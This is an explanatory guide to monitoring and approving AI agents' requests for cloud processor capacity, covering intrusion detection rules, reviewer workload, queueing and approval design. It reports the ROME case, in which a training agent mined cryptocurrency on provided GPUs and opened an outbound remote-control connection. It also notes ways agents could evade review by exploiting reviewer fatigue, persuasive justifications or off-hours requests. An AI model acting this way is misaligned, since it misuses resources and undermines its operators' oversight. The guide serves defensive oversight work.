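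AWS describes no increase request, so Elastic's rule for rare requesters would have had nothing to flag. This is unsurprising, because the intruders could start mining at once with the existing quota, and waiting for an increase would have given the victim time to notice them.

It is also unclear whether the quota-reading rule would have raised an alert. The group names that AWS published all refer to one region, us-east-1, and intruders who used only that region would have had no reason to read the quota in ten regions. If an alert had arrived after five minutes, a person would have had at most five more to read it, understand it and withdraw the credentials. The intruders used up the quotas, so they probably hit limits, but by then the miners were already running.

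Unusual provisioning was the strongest signal. Elastic has a rule that alerts when one identity prepares a container (a packaged program) from a public source with 8 or 16 processors and then launches it. The campaign did this with 16 processors. But Elastic wrote the rule to match this pattern of attack, so the match doesn't show how well the rule would catch a new one. AWS credits its detection service, GuardDuty, which picked up the unfamiliar network, commands unusual for the account, and traffic to known mining sites. If an agent had done the same from its usual machine, the network would not have triggered a warning, but the commands and traffic still could have.

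In one of the attacks that Datadog Security Labs observed in December 2023 and January 2024, the intruder created groups of mining containers in 17 regions in less than two minutes, without reading any quotas. Datadog suggests watching for spikes in commands that create infrastructure, especially in regions the customer has not used before. That would have caught this intruder, but again only once the machines were starting.

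In another case from the same research, an intruder tried to start two large machines in an unused region, and AWS refused until it had validated the request, which it said could take up to four hours. The company running the agents could put a similar hold on their first launch in any new region. Software would apply the hold immediately, and a reviewer could decide later whether to allow the launch.

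### ROME

The other case involves ROME, an AI agent described in the technical report *Let It Flow* (2025). A team using Alibaba's cloud trained the model to carry out tasks with software tools. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. The attempts ran in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep the model's actions from affecting other systems.

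Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of policy violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptomining. The team first treated this as an ordinary security incident, perhaps a misconfigured control on outgoing traffic or a break-in from outside. But the violations came back in several training runs, with no clear pattern in time. The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with the training records and found that the traffic coincided with particular attempts in which the agent had called tools and run code.

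According to *Let It Flow*, the agent mined cryptocurrency on GPUs that the team had provided for training. In one instance it also opened an outgoing connection that would let someone at an external address control the machine. No prompt had asked for either action, and the tasks did not require them. The account comes from ROME's developers and lacks outside confirmation, but they had little to gain from inventing it.

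The agent already had the GPUs, so it did not need to request an increase, hit a quota or start a machine, and none of the three classes of event would have included the mining. Usage figures might not have helped much either, because a GPU that is mining looks as busy as one that is training. Comparing GPU use with training progress might have shown that capacity was missing, if the agent had diverted enough of it.

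The team could trace the network alert to the agent because it had kept records of what the agent did and when. If a company's security team receives the firewall alerts and another team runs the agents, neither team may make the connection. Alerts from machines that agents use should therefore go to both teams, along with the identity of the agent that was running at the time.

### Misuse that produces no increase request

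Misuse of capacity already granted produces no increase request. The miners of November 2025 used quota that the customers already had, and ROME used GPUs that its developers had given it. An agent also doesn't have to ask for an increase if an automatic tool raises its quota ahead of demand, or if the agent deliberately stays under its cap.

If an agent's task needs 40 processors and its cap is 64, it can use the other 24 for something else without setting off any of these rules, which comes to 17,280 processor-hours over a 30-day month. A cap of 44 would leave only four spare processors, but ordinary variation in the work would produce more requests, and reviewers can handle only a limited number. An internal cap also does not limit an intruder who goes directly to the provider with administrative credentials, as the miners did. Only the provider quota does, which is a reason to keep that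 quota close to what the company uses.

The table applies this to the company with 500 agents. Its thresholds are starting values, and the company should test them on a few weeks of past logs to see how often each would have raised an event.

| Event | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Request to raise an agent's cap | Any request above the original 64 processors | The agent keeps its current cap until a reviewer decides |
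| Attempt by an agent to file an increase with the provider | One attempt, successful or not, through any tool or support case | Software stops new launches by the agent; a reviewer finds out where the command came from |
| Identical limit hits | The same attempt fails for an hour | Software pauses the job and tells the engineer responsible |
| Varied limit hits | Three different attempts in a row, or 20 in 24 hours | Software refuses further machines and opens one event for a reviewer |
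| Hits on a provider quota | Two or more agents in one project within an hour | Software opens one event for the whole project; a reviewer looks at every agent's use |
| Quota reads | Ten or more regions in any 30 seconds | Software records them and opens an event only if the same agent starts machines or requests an increase within a day |
| First launch in a new region, or first reservation of model capacity | One attempt without a matching change request | Software holds the launch or reservation until a reviewer decides |
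| Burst of new machines | More than 20 from one identity in five minutes | Software blocks further launches at once; a reviewer decides afterwards whether to restore them |
| Mining traffic or an unexplained outgoing connection from an agent's machine | One alert | Software isolates the machine; the security team and the agent's operators compare the alert with the agent's log |

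## Keeping the number of reviews within what people can handle

The number of events that reach a reviewer depends mostly on what the agents do when nothing is wrong. Suppose the company's 500 agents produce 1,000 events a day after software has merged the repeats. One is bad, such as a runaway job or an agent renting machines for work that nobody assigned. The other 999 come from large jobs, badly set caps and ordinary mistakes. At that volume the company can no longer send every increase request to a person. A rule has to flag some events for review, and software grants or dismisses the rest.

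### Why most flagged events are harmless

Three rates determine what the reviewer sees:

- The base rate, b, is the share of all events that are bad, here 1 in 1,000.
- The detection rate, d, is the share of bad events that the rule flags.
- The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless events that the rule flags.

Out of N events, the rule flags N × b × d bad ones and N × (1 − b) × f harmless ones. Precision, the share of flagged events that are bad, is therefore

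b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

The company could choose a broad rule that flags almost any odd event, or a narrow one that flags only the strangest. The rates in this table are illustrative, and the review time assumes five minutes per event.

| | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| Bad events flagged per day | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Harmless events flagged per day | 50 | 5 |
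| Precision | 1.8% | 12% |
| Review time per day | 4.2 hours | 28 minutes |

The broad rule's precision is low mainly because of its false-alarm rate. Catching every bad event instead of 90% would raise precision only from 1.8% to 2.0%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 3.5%.

This calculation comes from intrusion detection, the automatic search of computer logs for break-ins. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) uses it to show how few alarms would be real. Axelsson's example is a small installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two attacks, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 belong to an attack. If a detector flagged every attack record and 1 in 100,000 harmless records, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless records instead, about 2% would be.

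Axelsson also asked how many false alarms an operator will tolerate. He found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most lose faith in an alarm once half of its warnings are false. The narrow rule does far worse, since 88% of the events it flags are harmless. A reviewer can't simply ignore a quota request the way an operator can ignore an alarm, because an agent is waiting for an answer. The more likely failure is rubber-stamping, which means approving a request without examining it closely enough to refuse a bad one.

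### When a narrow rule stops more bad requests

Flagging a bad event helps only if the reviewer stops it. This example assumes that a reviewer with 51 events a day is overloaded and stops 30% of the bad ones, while a fresh reviewer with six stops 80%. The broad rule would then stop 0.9 × 30% = 0.27 bad events a day and the narrow rule 0.7 × 80% = 0.56, about twice as many for about a ninth of the work. The company should replace the assumed percentages with measured catch rates once it has tested its reviewers.

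The comparison reverses if any one of these values changes far enough while the others stay the same:

- The overloaded reviewer stops more than 62% of bad requests.
- The fresh reviewer stops fewer than 39%.
- The narrow rule flags fewer than 34% of bad events.

The broad rule is better if the share of flagged bad requests its reviewer stops is at least 78% of the share the narrow rule's reviewer stops (0.7 divided by 0.9). If workload made no difference and both reviewers stopped 80%, the broad rule would stop 72% of all bad requests and the narrow rule 56%. The case for flagging fewer events therefore depends on how much more lenient overload makes people, if at all.

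The best field evidence comes from patent offices. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on how institutions can govern AI output, cites research on examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, which were less often valid. The direction of the effect fits the assumption about overloaded reviewers, but its size doesn't carry over because examining a patent takes far longer than reviewing a request for processors.

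### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, worked out what happens when a reviewer tires in a specified way. He labelled 125 actions of coding agents himself: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. He deliberately included many hard cases, such as disguised deletion commands and harmless commands that look alarming. Simple rules and a language model then gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Software called a guard let actions with scores below a threshold run and sent the rest to the reviewer.

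The reviewer in this simulation is a formula. After ℓ reviews, the chance of stopping a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer stops every dangerous action for the first 25 reviews, half of them by the 50th, and one in five from the 65th onwards. Turan tried three capacities and varied the threshold to find the escalation rate at which the fewest dangerous actions got through.

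| Capacity | Escalation rate with least harm | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through when the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every level of reviewer capacity, escalating everything did worse than escalating at the best lower rate. Escalating too few actions lets dangerous ones run without review, while escalating too many wears out the reviewer.

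Turan assumed the fatigue, though, rather than measuring it in people, and he says the result follows from the formula. The best escalation rates also suit his unusual set of actions, 66% of which are labeled dangerous. A company with one bad event in 1,000 has no reason to escalate 64% of its events.

The formula can still test the running example's assumption about overload. If the reviewer's count restarts each morning and capacity is 10, the broad rule stops 0.60 bad events a day and the narrow rule stops 0.70. At a capacity of 18 the two rules are about equal, and at 25 the broad rule stops 0.78 and the narrow rule 0.70. Whatever the capacity, the formula has a reviewer with 51 events stopping at least about half of the bad ones on average, never as few as 30%. The earlier figures therefore assume a more severe decline than Turan does, and a company whose reviewers can handle 25 requests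 well should probably choose a rule broader than the narrow one.

To see whether people would agree on what is risky, Turan also had a language model label the same actions as three different reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one compliance-minded. These personas agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The pragmatic one called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one 45. Human reviewers might agree more or less. If they also disagree, a company's false-alarm rate will depend on who decides which past events were bad, so at least two people should label those events.

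An attacker can also exploit a reviewer's fatigue. In another simulation with a capacity of 25, Turan hid one malicious action behind harmless ones. A guard that escalated 88% of routine actions let the attack through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. One that escalated 26% stopped every attack until there were about 100 harmless actions. An intruder who controls several agents could do the same with small, reasonable requests for processors. Letting each agent have only one open request at a time would slow this down, though an intruder with forty agents could still have forty requests open at once.

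### Why waiting times climb

*Flow-by-Flow* gives the minimum condition for keeping up with reviews as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items that need review, L is the time each one takes, and C is the reviewer time available. The broad rule needs 254 minutes of review a day, but a reviewer with four hours has only 240. About three more requests would go unanswered each day, and the backlog would approach 60 after twenty working days.

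The review load also grows with the number of agents. If the company had 5,000 agents that behaved like its current 500, the broad rule would require 42 hours of review a day and the narrow rule nearly five. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) reports a similar problem in a simulation of central approval for organisations that share data. At the lowest submission rate, three approvers could keep up with 200 participants, but with 500 the queue grew without limit. A checkpoint's success in a pilot with 50 agents may therefore be weak evidence that it will work with 500.

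Meeting the condition on average is not enough, because requests arrive unevenly. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard result from queueing theory to people who review AI output. For a single reviewer, the average wait before a review begins is

ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × the average review time.

Here ρ is utilisation, the share of the reviewer's available time spent on reviews, and c² measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their average). The table shows the wait when the average review takes five minutes.

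| Utilisation | Average wait if c² = 1 | Average wait if c² = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 80% | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 90% | 45 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 95% | 95 minutes | 3.2 hours |
| 99% | 8.3 hours | 16.5 hours |

Raising a reviewer's utilisation from 50% to 80% adds 15 minutes to the wait, while raising it from 95% to 99% adds more than six hours, because a reviewer can clear a backlog only in the time that new requests leave free. If a busy morning creates an hour of extra work, a reviewer at 50% utilisation needs two hours to catch up. A reviewer at 95% needs 20 hours, and another burst has probably arrived by then.

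A few long reviews make waits longer. If 19 requests in 20 take three minutes and the twentieth takes 43, the average is still five minutes, but c² is about 3 and every wait doubles. Giving the long reviews to someone else helps.

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently and that the reviewer is always on duty. Neither assumption holds for agents, because a shortage of one type of machine can stop dozens of agents within minutes, and many agents run all night. Real waits will usually be longer than those in the table.

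At 90% utilisation, the average wait falls from 45 minutes with one reviewer to about 21 with two who share a queue (for c² = 1), because a long request no longer blocks everything behind it. This result comes from the formula for several reviewers that *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) uses to tie escalation rules to staffing. SARC is a design for enforcing rules on agents while they run. It compares the wait with the time during which someone can still easily undo the action. If the wait is longer, review comes too late, and the company must add reviewers, flag fewer events or have software block the action.

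An increase request can wait for a person to review it, because the agent gets no extra quota in the meantime. If a burst of machines is already running, software has to act before a person reviews it.

Congestion may also change how carefully people check. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer examines an item only if its apparent risk of error exceeds a threshold, which rises with the harm of keeping other items waiting. In one numerical example, risky items became more common, the queue grew, and the threshold rose from about 11% to 33%. The result isn't based on data from real reviewers, but it suggests that even a rational reviewer who never tires would be more lenient under load. The threshold falls as missed errors become more harmful, so reviewers who see what a runaway job would cost have a reason to keep checking.

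### When an agent should ask at all

The discussion so far has treated the number of requests as fixed, but an agent that needs more processors may be able to try something else before asking for them. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person. Each agent lacks a piece of information, such as the longest delivery time a manager will accept. In each period, it can either search old records for the answer or do work that doesn't depend on the answer, and it can also send the person a question. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. Delays, searches, interruptions and answers all add penalties, and the aim is to keep the total low.

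An agent can keep searching after it asks a person a question, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer before the person gets to it. In one of the paper's examples, this option gives the person more questions to answer. The person is available half the time, and a search has a 50% chance of success. Without withdrawal, the agent does best to search first and ask only if the search fails, so the person answers half the time. With withdrawal, the agent does best to ask at once, because it can take the question back, and the person answers 75% of the time. Total cost still falls slightly, from 3.60 to 3.55, because the task finishes sooner.

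Wang and colleagues also prove that any ranking that scores each task separately will in some cases put the wrong question first. In their example, task A is urgent, but its agent will probably find the answer itself. Task B is less urgent, but its agent probably won't find the answer without help. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first, because A's agent may well finish without help and leave the person free for the third task.

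The proposed policy estimates how much each pair of tasks delays the other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its cost was on average within 0.07% of the optimum and 18 to 31% below that of three simple rules, such as always asking. The policy needs estimates of how often the person is available and how often searches succeed. In a test with wrong estimates, its cost was at most about 10% above the optimum.

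For quota requests, the closest equivalent to a search is an agent looking for idle machines of its own to delete. If it finds enough, it can withdraw the request. The company should keep withdrawn requests in the log, because otherwise an agent could test what it can ask for without leaving a record. It should also limit the search to the agent's own machines, because an agent that looks for spare capacity in another project saves the reviewer a decision by bypassing the review.

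A checkpoint is necessary because a reviewer has to decide whether the agent should get the machines at all. The model leaves out that decision, since the person in it supplies facts and is always right. It can help a company reduce and prioritize honest requests, but not handle dishonest ones.

### Ways to cut the load, and what they cost

The easiest first step in reducing the number of reviews is to set better caps. If each of the 500 agents begins one job a day and the cap covers 95% of jobs, 25 jobs a day will need a request. If the cap covers 99%, five will. But the higher cap also gives every agent with an ordinary job more processors that it could misuse without asking.

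Separate caps for different kinds of work reduce that cost, and an algorithm can help set them. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, point out that crude usage limits waste money on work that stops halfway. They describe a method in which an AI agent estimates how much each task would gain from each possible budget, and an ordinary optimisation algorithm then divides the total. In early experiments, this preserved more of the quality of an unlimited run than letting a language model divide the budget, and the advantage grew as the budget shrank. The weakness is that an agent that exaggerates its estimates gets a higher cap without human review.

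The software can group requests from different agents as well as merge one agent's retries. When thirty agents with the same kind of task need the same higher cap, making one decision for all of them saves nearly two and a half hours of review. But a wrong decision then affects all thirty, and one bad request can be approved along with the others. The software should group requests only if the task, amount and machine type all match, and it should leave out any agent whose recent use looks different.

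With pre-approved allowances, agents don't have to request small increases. The company might let any agent go from 64 to 96 processors for a day without review. If all 500 agents did so at once, they could use 16,000 extra processors, far more than the company's limit of 6,000 on their combined use. A shared allowance of 640 extra processors is safer because it covers only twenty agents at a time, and the twenty-first has to ask. The software should measure each allowance from the original cap and let it expire, because otherwise an agent could keep raising its limit in small steps.

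Software can screen everything the broad rule flags and pass only some of it to a person. Suppose it clears 90% of the harmless events and wrongly clears 10% of the bad ones. The person then gets about six events a day instead of 51. If they stop 80% of the bad events they see, the software and the person together stop 0.65 a day, compared with 0.56 under the narrow rule. The combination stops more than the narrow rule as long as the software wrongly clears fewer than 22% of bad events.

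AI companies already filter this way on a much larger scale. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week and that, after software filters and summarises the flags, people read about 50 of those transcripts, or one in 2,000. Pistillo and colleagues treat this as a weakening of human oversight. Outsiders can't tell from these numbers alone whether that is right, because they don't know how many bad transcripts the filter removed.

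When software clears an increase request, the agent gets the increase without human review, even if the software is wrong. If the software is a language model that reads the agent's explanation, a persuasive explanation may fool it. Besanson distrusts any check that needs another call to a language model, partly because that makes the check as unpredictable as the agent. It is safer for software to clear requests based on amounts, past use and the assigned task, which it can compare without a language model, and for a person to judge the explanation.

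Sampling after the fact avoids delaying agents because a person reviews some of the unflagged events later. But it can't prevent harm done before the review, and random samples find rare events very slowly. The narrow rule leaves about 994 events a day unflagged, of which an average of 0.3 are bad. Checking 20 of them at random would take a person 100 minutes a day and find a bad one about every 166 days. Checking the largest increases, or the agents with the most unused machines, should find more. Random samples are still useful for finding kinds of problems that no rule covers.

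### Setting thresholds from reviewer hours

A company usually knows how many hours its reviewers have before it knows its false-alarm rate, so the hours are a sensible starting point. For example, two reviewers who each have one hour a day give the company two hours of review time a day.

1. Time some careful reviews, including the minutes spent looking up the agent's task and its machines. Use the average and not the median, because the long reviews fill the queue. Here the average is five minutes.
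2. Plan to fill only part of the time. At 70% of 120 minutes, the reviewers have 84 minutes, or 16 reviews a day. Most requests will wait for the next session whatever the utilisation, but the spare 36 minutes let the reviewers catch up after a burst.
3. Set aside reviews for events that always need a person, such as an agent's attempt to file an increase with the provider, and for samples and test requests. If these take four a day, 12 remain.
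4. Give every other event from the past four weeks a risk score, and choose the threshold that would have flagged 12 on an average day. With 1,000 events a day this means a false-alarm rate of about 1.1%, between the narrow rule and the broad one. Then look at the busiest days. If one would have produced 40, decide now which events could have waited.
5. Estimate the detection rate, and expect the estimate to be rough. Four weeks contain about 28 bad events, and if the rule flags 20 of them, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 55 to 85%. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives a starker example: a random sample of 100 items with two defects, where a single missed defect changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Adding simulated bad events to the old logs gives a firmer estimate, at least for the kinds of trouble that someone thought to simulate.
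6. Decide what happens when nobody answers in time. Besanson requires denial by default, which for an increase request means that the agent stays at its current cap. Approving requests when a timer runs out would make the checkpoint disappear on exactly the days when the queue is longest.
7. Watch how long reviews take. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), attention may be slipping if reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or if complicated requests take no longer than simple ones. In either case, raise the threshold or add hours before trusting the approvals again.
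8. Repeat the calculation whenever the number of agents changes. With 1,000 agents, the same threshold would flag about 24 events a day instead of 12. The company would then need nearly twice the hours, or a higher threshold that misses more of the bad events.

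## Deciding a request: what the reviewer sees and can do

A reviewer with five minutes for a request has little time to look things up, so the page should already show the relevant facts. Suppose one of the company's research agents has to compare 100 versions of a statistical model. It has finished four in two hours, on four machines that together use its whole cap of 64 virtual processors. It now asks for 512 processors for six hours to run the other 96. Each processor costs an assumed $0.05 an hour.

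### What a request should contain

The providers' own forms omit most of what the reviewer needs, so the company has to design its own form. AWS's *request_service_quota_increase* has no field for a reason, an end date or the cost. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* also has no field for an end date. It has one for a justification, but Google Cloud's *Implement common use cases* describes the justification as optional. *REST Resource* also requires an email address with every increase request in case Google needs more information.

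| Fact | Why the reviewer needs it | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Task and owner | The owner can confirm that someone wants this work done on this scale | The task record, which the agent must not be able to edit |
| Current cap and actual use | An agent with idle processors may not need more | Usage records |
| Amount requested | It determines how much the agent could misuse at once | The agent's estimate |
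| Duration | An increase without an end date can go on costing money after the job is done | The agent's estimate |
| Maximum extra cost | The reviewer can compare it with what the result is worth | Software, from the amount, the duration and the price |
| What the agent tried within its cap | Deleting idle machines may free enough room | The agent's account, which its command log can confirm |
| What happens after a refusal | A late job may be acceptable where a failed one is not | The agent's account, with any deadline confirmed by the owner |

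The consequences of a refusal can settle the decision. With 64 processors, the agent finishes four versions every two hours, so the other 96 would take 48 hours instead of six. A refusal does little harm if the owner needs the comparison next week, but most of the comparison will be missing if the owner needs it tomorrow morning.

### What the agent claims and what the system measures

Because the agent writes its own justification, the page should show the measured facts first and label the justification as the agent's. It should also label the amount and duration as estimates, because a number such as "six hours" can easily look like a measurement.

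Such estimates may be poor even when the agent is honest. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to predict how many tokens they would use on 500 coding problems. The agents could first inspect the code and run preliminary commands. All eight still tended to underestimate, and the correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, where 1 would be perfect. The study measured token use, not processor use, but an agent that can't foresee how often it will have to redo its work will probably misjudge both. A job that overruns its six hours is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty.

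Reviewers should rely more on the agent's recent use and results than on their own sense, or the agent's, of how large a job ought to be. Bai and colleagues compared token use with experts' estimates of how long each problem would take a human developer. On 6.7% of the problems that the experts expected to take less than 15 minutes, agents used more tokens than on the average problem rated at over an hour.

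nOps, which sells software for managing cloud and AI spending, has a request page that puts the two kinds of information side by side. It handles spending caps on people's AI subscriptions, not processor caps for agents. According to the company's own description, the reviewer sees the current limit, the requested limit and the justification, along with the person's actual usage. The reviewer can change the amount before approving it. A separate list shows people who have run out of their allowance, even if they haven't filed a request, and marks any request opened from that list as automatic. A company that reviews agents' limit hits could copy this, since a limit hit comes with no justification.

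For people on that list, the page also shows a software-generated "Why this change" summary. For an agent's request, the reviewer would need to know whether such a summary was based only on usage records or also on the agent's messages. If it was also based on the messages, the agent's claims could appear in text that looks independent.

A processor can be busy with the wrong work, as ROME's GPUs were. Finished work is harder to fake, so the page for this request should show how many versions the agent has completed, and other software should check that the result files exist and contain plausible values.

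### The possible decisions

Many approval prompts offer little more than yes or no. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a wider range of interventions, including changing an action, narrowing the agent's permissions and delaying the action until a condition holds. Tallam tested the software that makes these decisions but not a full system with live agents, so the range is a design proposal. For a quota request, the reviewer needs at least six choices.

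**Granting the request** is reasonable if the task record, the usage and the results all support the amount. The reviewer can attach a condition, such as deleting idle machines first.

The reviewer can **grant less** than the agent requested, such as 256 processors instead of 512. The agent would then finish in 12 hours, which may be soon enough. The agent has to be told that it received less. Tallam's design returns a modified action to the agent as if it were the original, so an agent that planned for 512 processors might keep hitting a limit of 256. Google Cloud avoids this for provider quotas by reporting the granted value, and it can add an explanation.

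**The reviewer can grant the increase for a limited period**, either the length of the job or a short trial. A two-hour trial at 128 processors would cost at most $6.40 extra, and the agent should finish eight versions in that time instead of four. If it still finishes only four, the extra processors aren't helping.

Some evidence supports granting part of a request and measuring the agent's use before granting the rest. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that learns from completed runs to forecast how many tokens an agent will use. Across four sets of tasks and six models, its average error was about 2% higher than that of the best competing method before a task began, but about 28% lower once the agent was working and the program could update its forecast. In a replay of recorded runs, budgets based on these forecasts used 21% fewer tokens than fixed budgets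 while letting the same share of runs finish. These results again concern tokens, and nobody ran the budgets on live agents.

The reviewer can **ask the agent or the owner a question**. The agent can answer a technical question, such as why it needs 16 processors for each version, but only the owner can say whether the company wants all 100 versions. A question delays the job, so the reviewer should ask only if the answer could change the decision.

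A reviewer who **refuses** a request should give the agent a reason it can act on. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which the agent receives the approver's reason with the refusal. If the reason is "You have 52 idle processors", the agent knows what to fix, but if it is "the justification is too vague", the agent mostly learns to write a better justification. A refusal may also affect whether the agent asks next time.

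If the records suggest misuse, the reviewer should be able to stop the agent with one action and investigate, because a refusal alone leaves the agent with 64 processors that it can go on misusing. Podala Narasimha's version of that action withdraws the agent's credentials, shuts the agent down, isolates it from the network and ends its open sessions. In a quota investigation, it would be better to isolate the rented machines than to delete them at once, because their disks and running programs may show what the agent was doing.

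### From 64 to 512 processors

The maximum extra cost of an increase is

(new cap − old cap) × hours × price per processor-hour.

The extra cost for six hours is 448 × 6 × $0.05, or about $134. If the company left the new cap in place and the agent used all of it for 30 days, the extra cost would be 448 × 720 × $0.05, or about $16,100. The second bill would be 120 times as large, although the reviewer would have approved the same number of processors in both cases.

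If the request is accurate, though, the increase may not make the job more expensive. The first four versions took 64 processors two hours, or 32 processor-hours each. The other 96 therefore need 3,072 processor-hours, which 512 processors provide in six hours. That costs about $154 whether the agent spreads the work over six hours or 48. The $134 is how much more the agent could spend during those six hours with the increase, and the owner would get the results 42 hours earlier.

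If the usage records and result files match this account, the reviewer should probably approve the request. Agents tend to underestimate the time they need, so eight hours might be a better limit than six. That would raise the maximum extra cost to about $179.

Suppose instead that the usage records show only 12 of the 64 processors busy during those two hours. Each version took six processor-hours, not 32, so the remaining 96 versions need only 576 processor-hours. The agent could finish them in nine hours under its existing cap, for about $29, if it kept every processor busy. With 512 processors and the same share of them busy, the job would take six hours and cost about $154. The reviewer should refuse the increase and tell the agent, or the engineer responsible, to spread the work across all 64 processors.

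The opposite mismatch is more worrying. Suppose all 64 processors have been busy for 12 hours and the agent has finished only four versions. If earlier jobs of this kind needed 32 processor-hours per version, the four should have taken 128, but the agent has used 768, leaving 640 unexplained. Failed attempts could account for them. Bai and colleagues found that when an agent attempted the same problem several times, its most expensive attempts involved more repeated viewing and editing of the same files but were no more accurate. An agent that was mining cryptocurrency, as ROME did, would leave a similar gap. The reviewer should pause this agent and check what the machines are running, because with eight times as many processors, either problem could use up processor time eight times as fast.

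Even if the usage is fine, the task may be wrong. If the task record specifies 20 versions, the agent may have expanded the job on its own, or the owner may have asked for more in a message that isn't in the record. The reviewer should ask the owner and leave the cap at 64 until the owner replies. If the owner wanted only 20, the remaining 16 will take eight hours without an increase.

### Tying the approval to one request

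An approval for this job shouldn't let the agent obtain processors for another. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some products, including ChatGPT Actions, tie an approval to the tool rather than the literal command. If a company did this with a tool that raises caps, a reviewer's approval of 512 processors might also cover a later request for 5,000.

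Podala Narasimha ties each approval to a hash of the tool and its arguments. A hash is a short value computed from data, and it changes if any of the data changes. The software computes the hash when the reviewer approves the request and again before it raises the cap, and it refuses the increase if the two differ. The hash can reveal changes only in the data it covers, so the arguments should include the agent, the task, the region, the machine type, the amount and the end time.

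A matching hash doesn't stop the agent from using the same approval twice. If the approved command adds 448 processors, running it twice raises the cap to 960. A command that sets the cap to 512 is safer, but running it again the next day would still renew the increase. An expiry date limits how long the agent can reuse the approval. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing rules about what agents may do, adds single-use permits. Its software marks the permit as used before running the approved command, and the permit stays used even if the command fails.

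That last rule could be a nuisance if the permit covered starting the machines, because the provider might have none of the right type left and the agent would then need a second approval for the same work. A simpler option is for the permit to cover changing the internal cap, which the company's own software does. The agent can then retry its launches under the new cap without asking again.

*Agenra* also checks the permit and the quota separately, so an approval does not override a limit. An approval should not override the company's limit of 6,000 processors on its agents' combined use either. If the agents are already using 5,800, this one can start only 200 more until others finish, even if the reviewer has approved more.

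### Letting the approval expire

An approval needs more than one time limit. Keeper's *Configuring the approval duration*, which covers software for controlling access to files, describes three default limits. A pending request expires after 72 hours, an unused approval after 24, and the access itself after four. For the model comparison, the increase could end six hours after the first extra machine starts, and the approval could lapse if the agent hasn't started one within a day. Without the one-day limit, the agent could save the approval and use it later for different work.

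The third limit matters most for cost, and a company can easily implement it wrongly. BeyondTrust, which sells software for granting temporary access, uses time limits in two ways. For access to an application, the limit covers only when the user may start it, and an application that is already running stays open after the limit expires. For administrator access, the limit covers the whole session. A processor cap behaves like the application limit if software checks it only when the agent starts a machine. After six hours the cap would return to 64, but the 28 extra machines would keep running and cost about $538 a day.

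The software therefore has to lower the cap and then shut down the extra machines. It should warn the agent half an hour beforehand so that the agent can save its work. If the job needs more time, the agent can file a new request, and the reviewer can judge the new request by what the agent did with the first increase.

Scheduling another review is a weaker safeguard than ending an increase automatically. nOps gives temporary approvals a review date, by default the end of the current month. This suits a monthly spending cap, but an increase approved on 2 October and meant to last six hours would not be reviewed again until 31 October. By then, if nothing else had ended it, the agent could have spent about $15,600 extra.

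### When nobody answers

If the agent sends its request at 5 p.m. and the reviewer approves it in full at 9 a.m. the next day, the default the company has chosen determines what happens in between.

Tallam's design suspends the agent until the reviewer responds, and the definition of this step includes no timeout. Suspension is right for an agent under suspicion, but it wastes an honest agent's time. In *Agent-First Tool API*, only the action that needs approval waits, and the agent can continue other tasks. In the model comparison, the agent would keep running versions on the 64 processors it already has.

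| Default until 9 a.m. | Versions finished overnight, of 96 | When the job finishes | Maximum spending above the old cap overnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the agent | 0 | 3 p.m. | None |
| Refuse and close the request | 32, or 0 if the agent gives up | 1 p.m. or 3 p.m., if the agent asks again by 9 a.m. | None |
| Keep the old limit and leave the request open | 32 | 1 p.m. | None |
| Grant 128 processors until 9 a.m. | 64 | 11 a.m. | $51 |

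Suspending the agent adds no new spending, but if its four machines stay on, the company pays about $51 for them to sit idle, as much as the temporary increase could cost.

Closing the request keeps reviewers from deciding on old information. In Microsoft's service for requesting administrative roles, approvers have 24 hours to respond, after which the staff member has to submit a new request. An agent, however, might treat the automatic refusal as a decision against the job and abandon work that the owner needs.

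For most jobs, the best default is to keep the old limit and leave the request open. The temporary increase would save only two more hours here, and it would let every agent get extra processors at night without review. An agent, or an intruder using its credentials, could learn to exploit this by making requests at 5 p.m.

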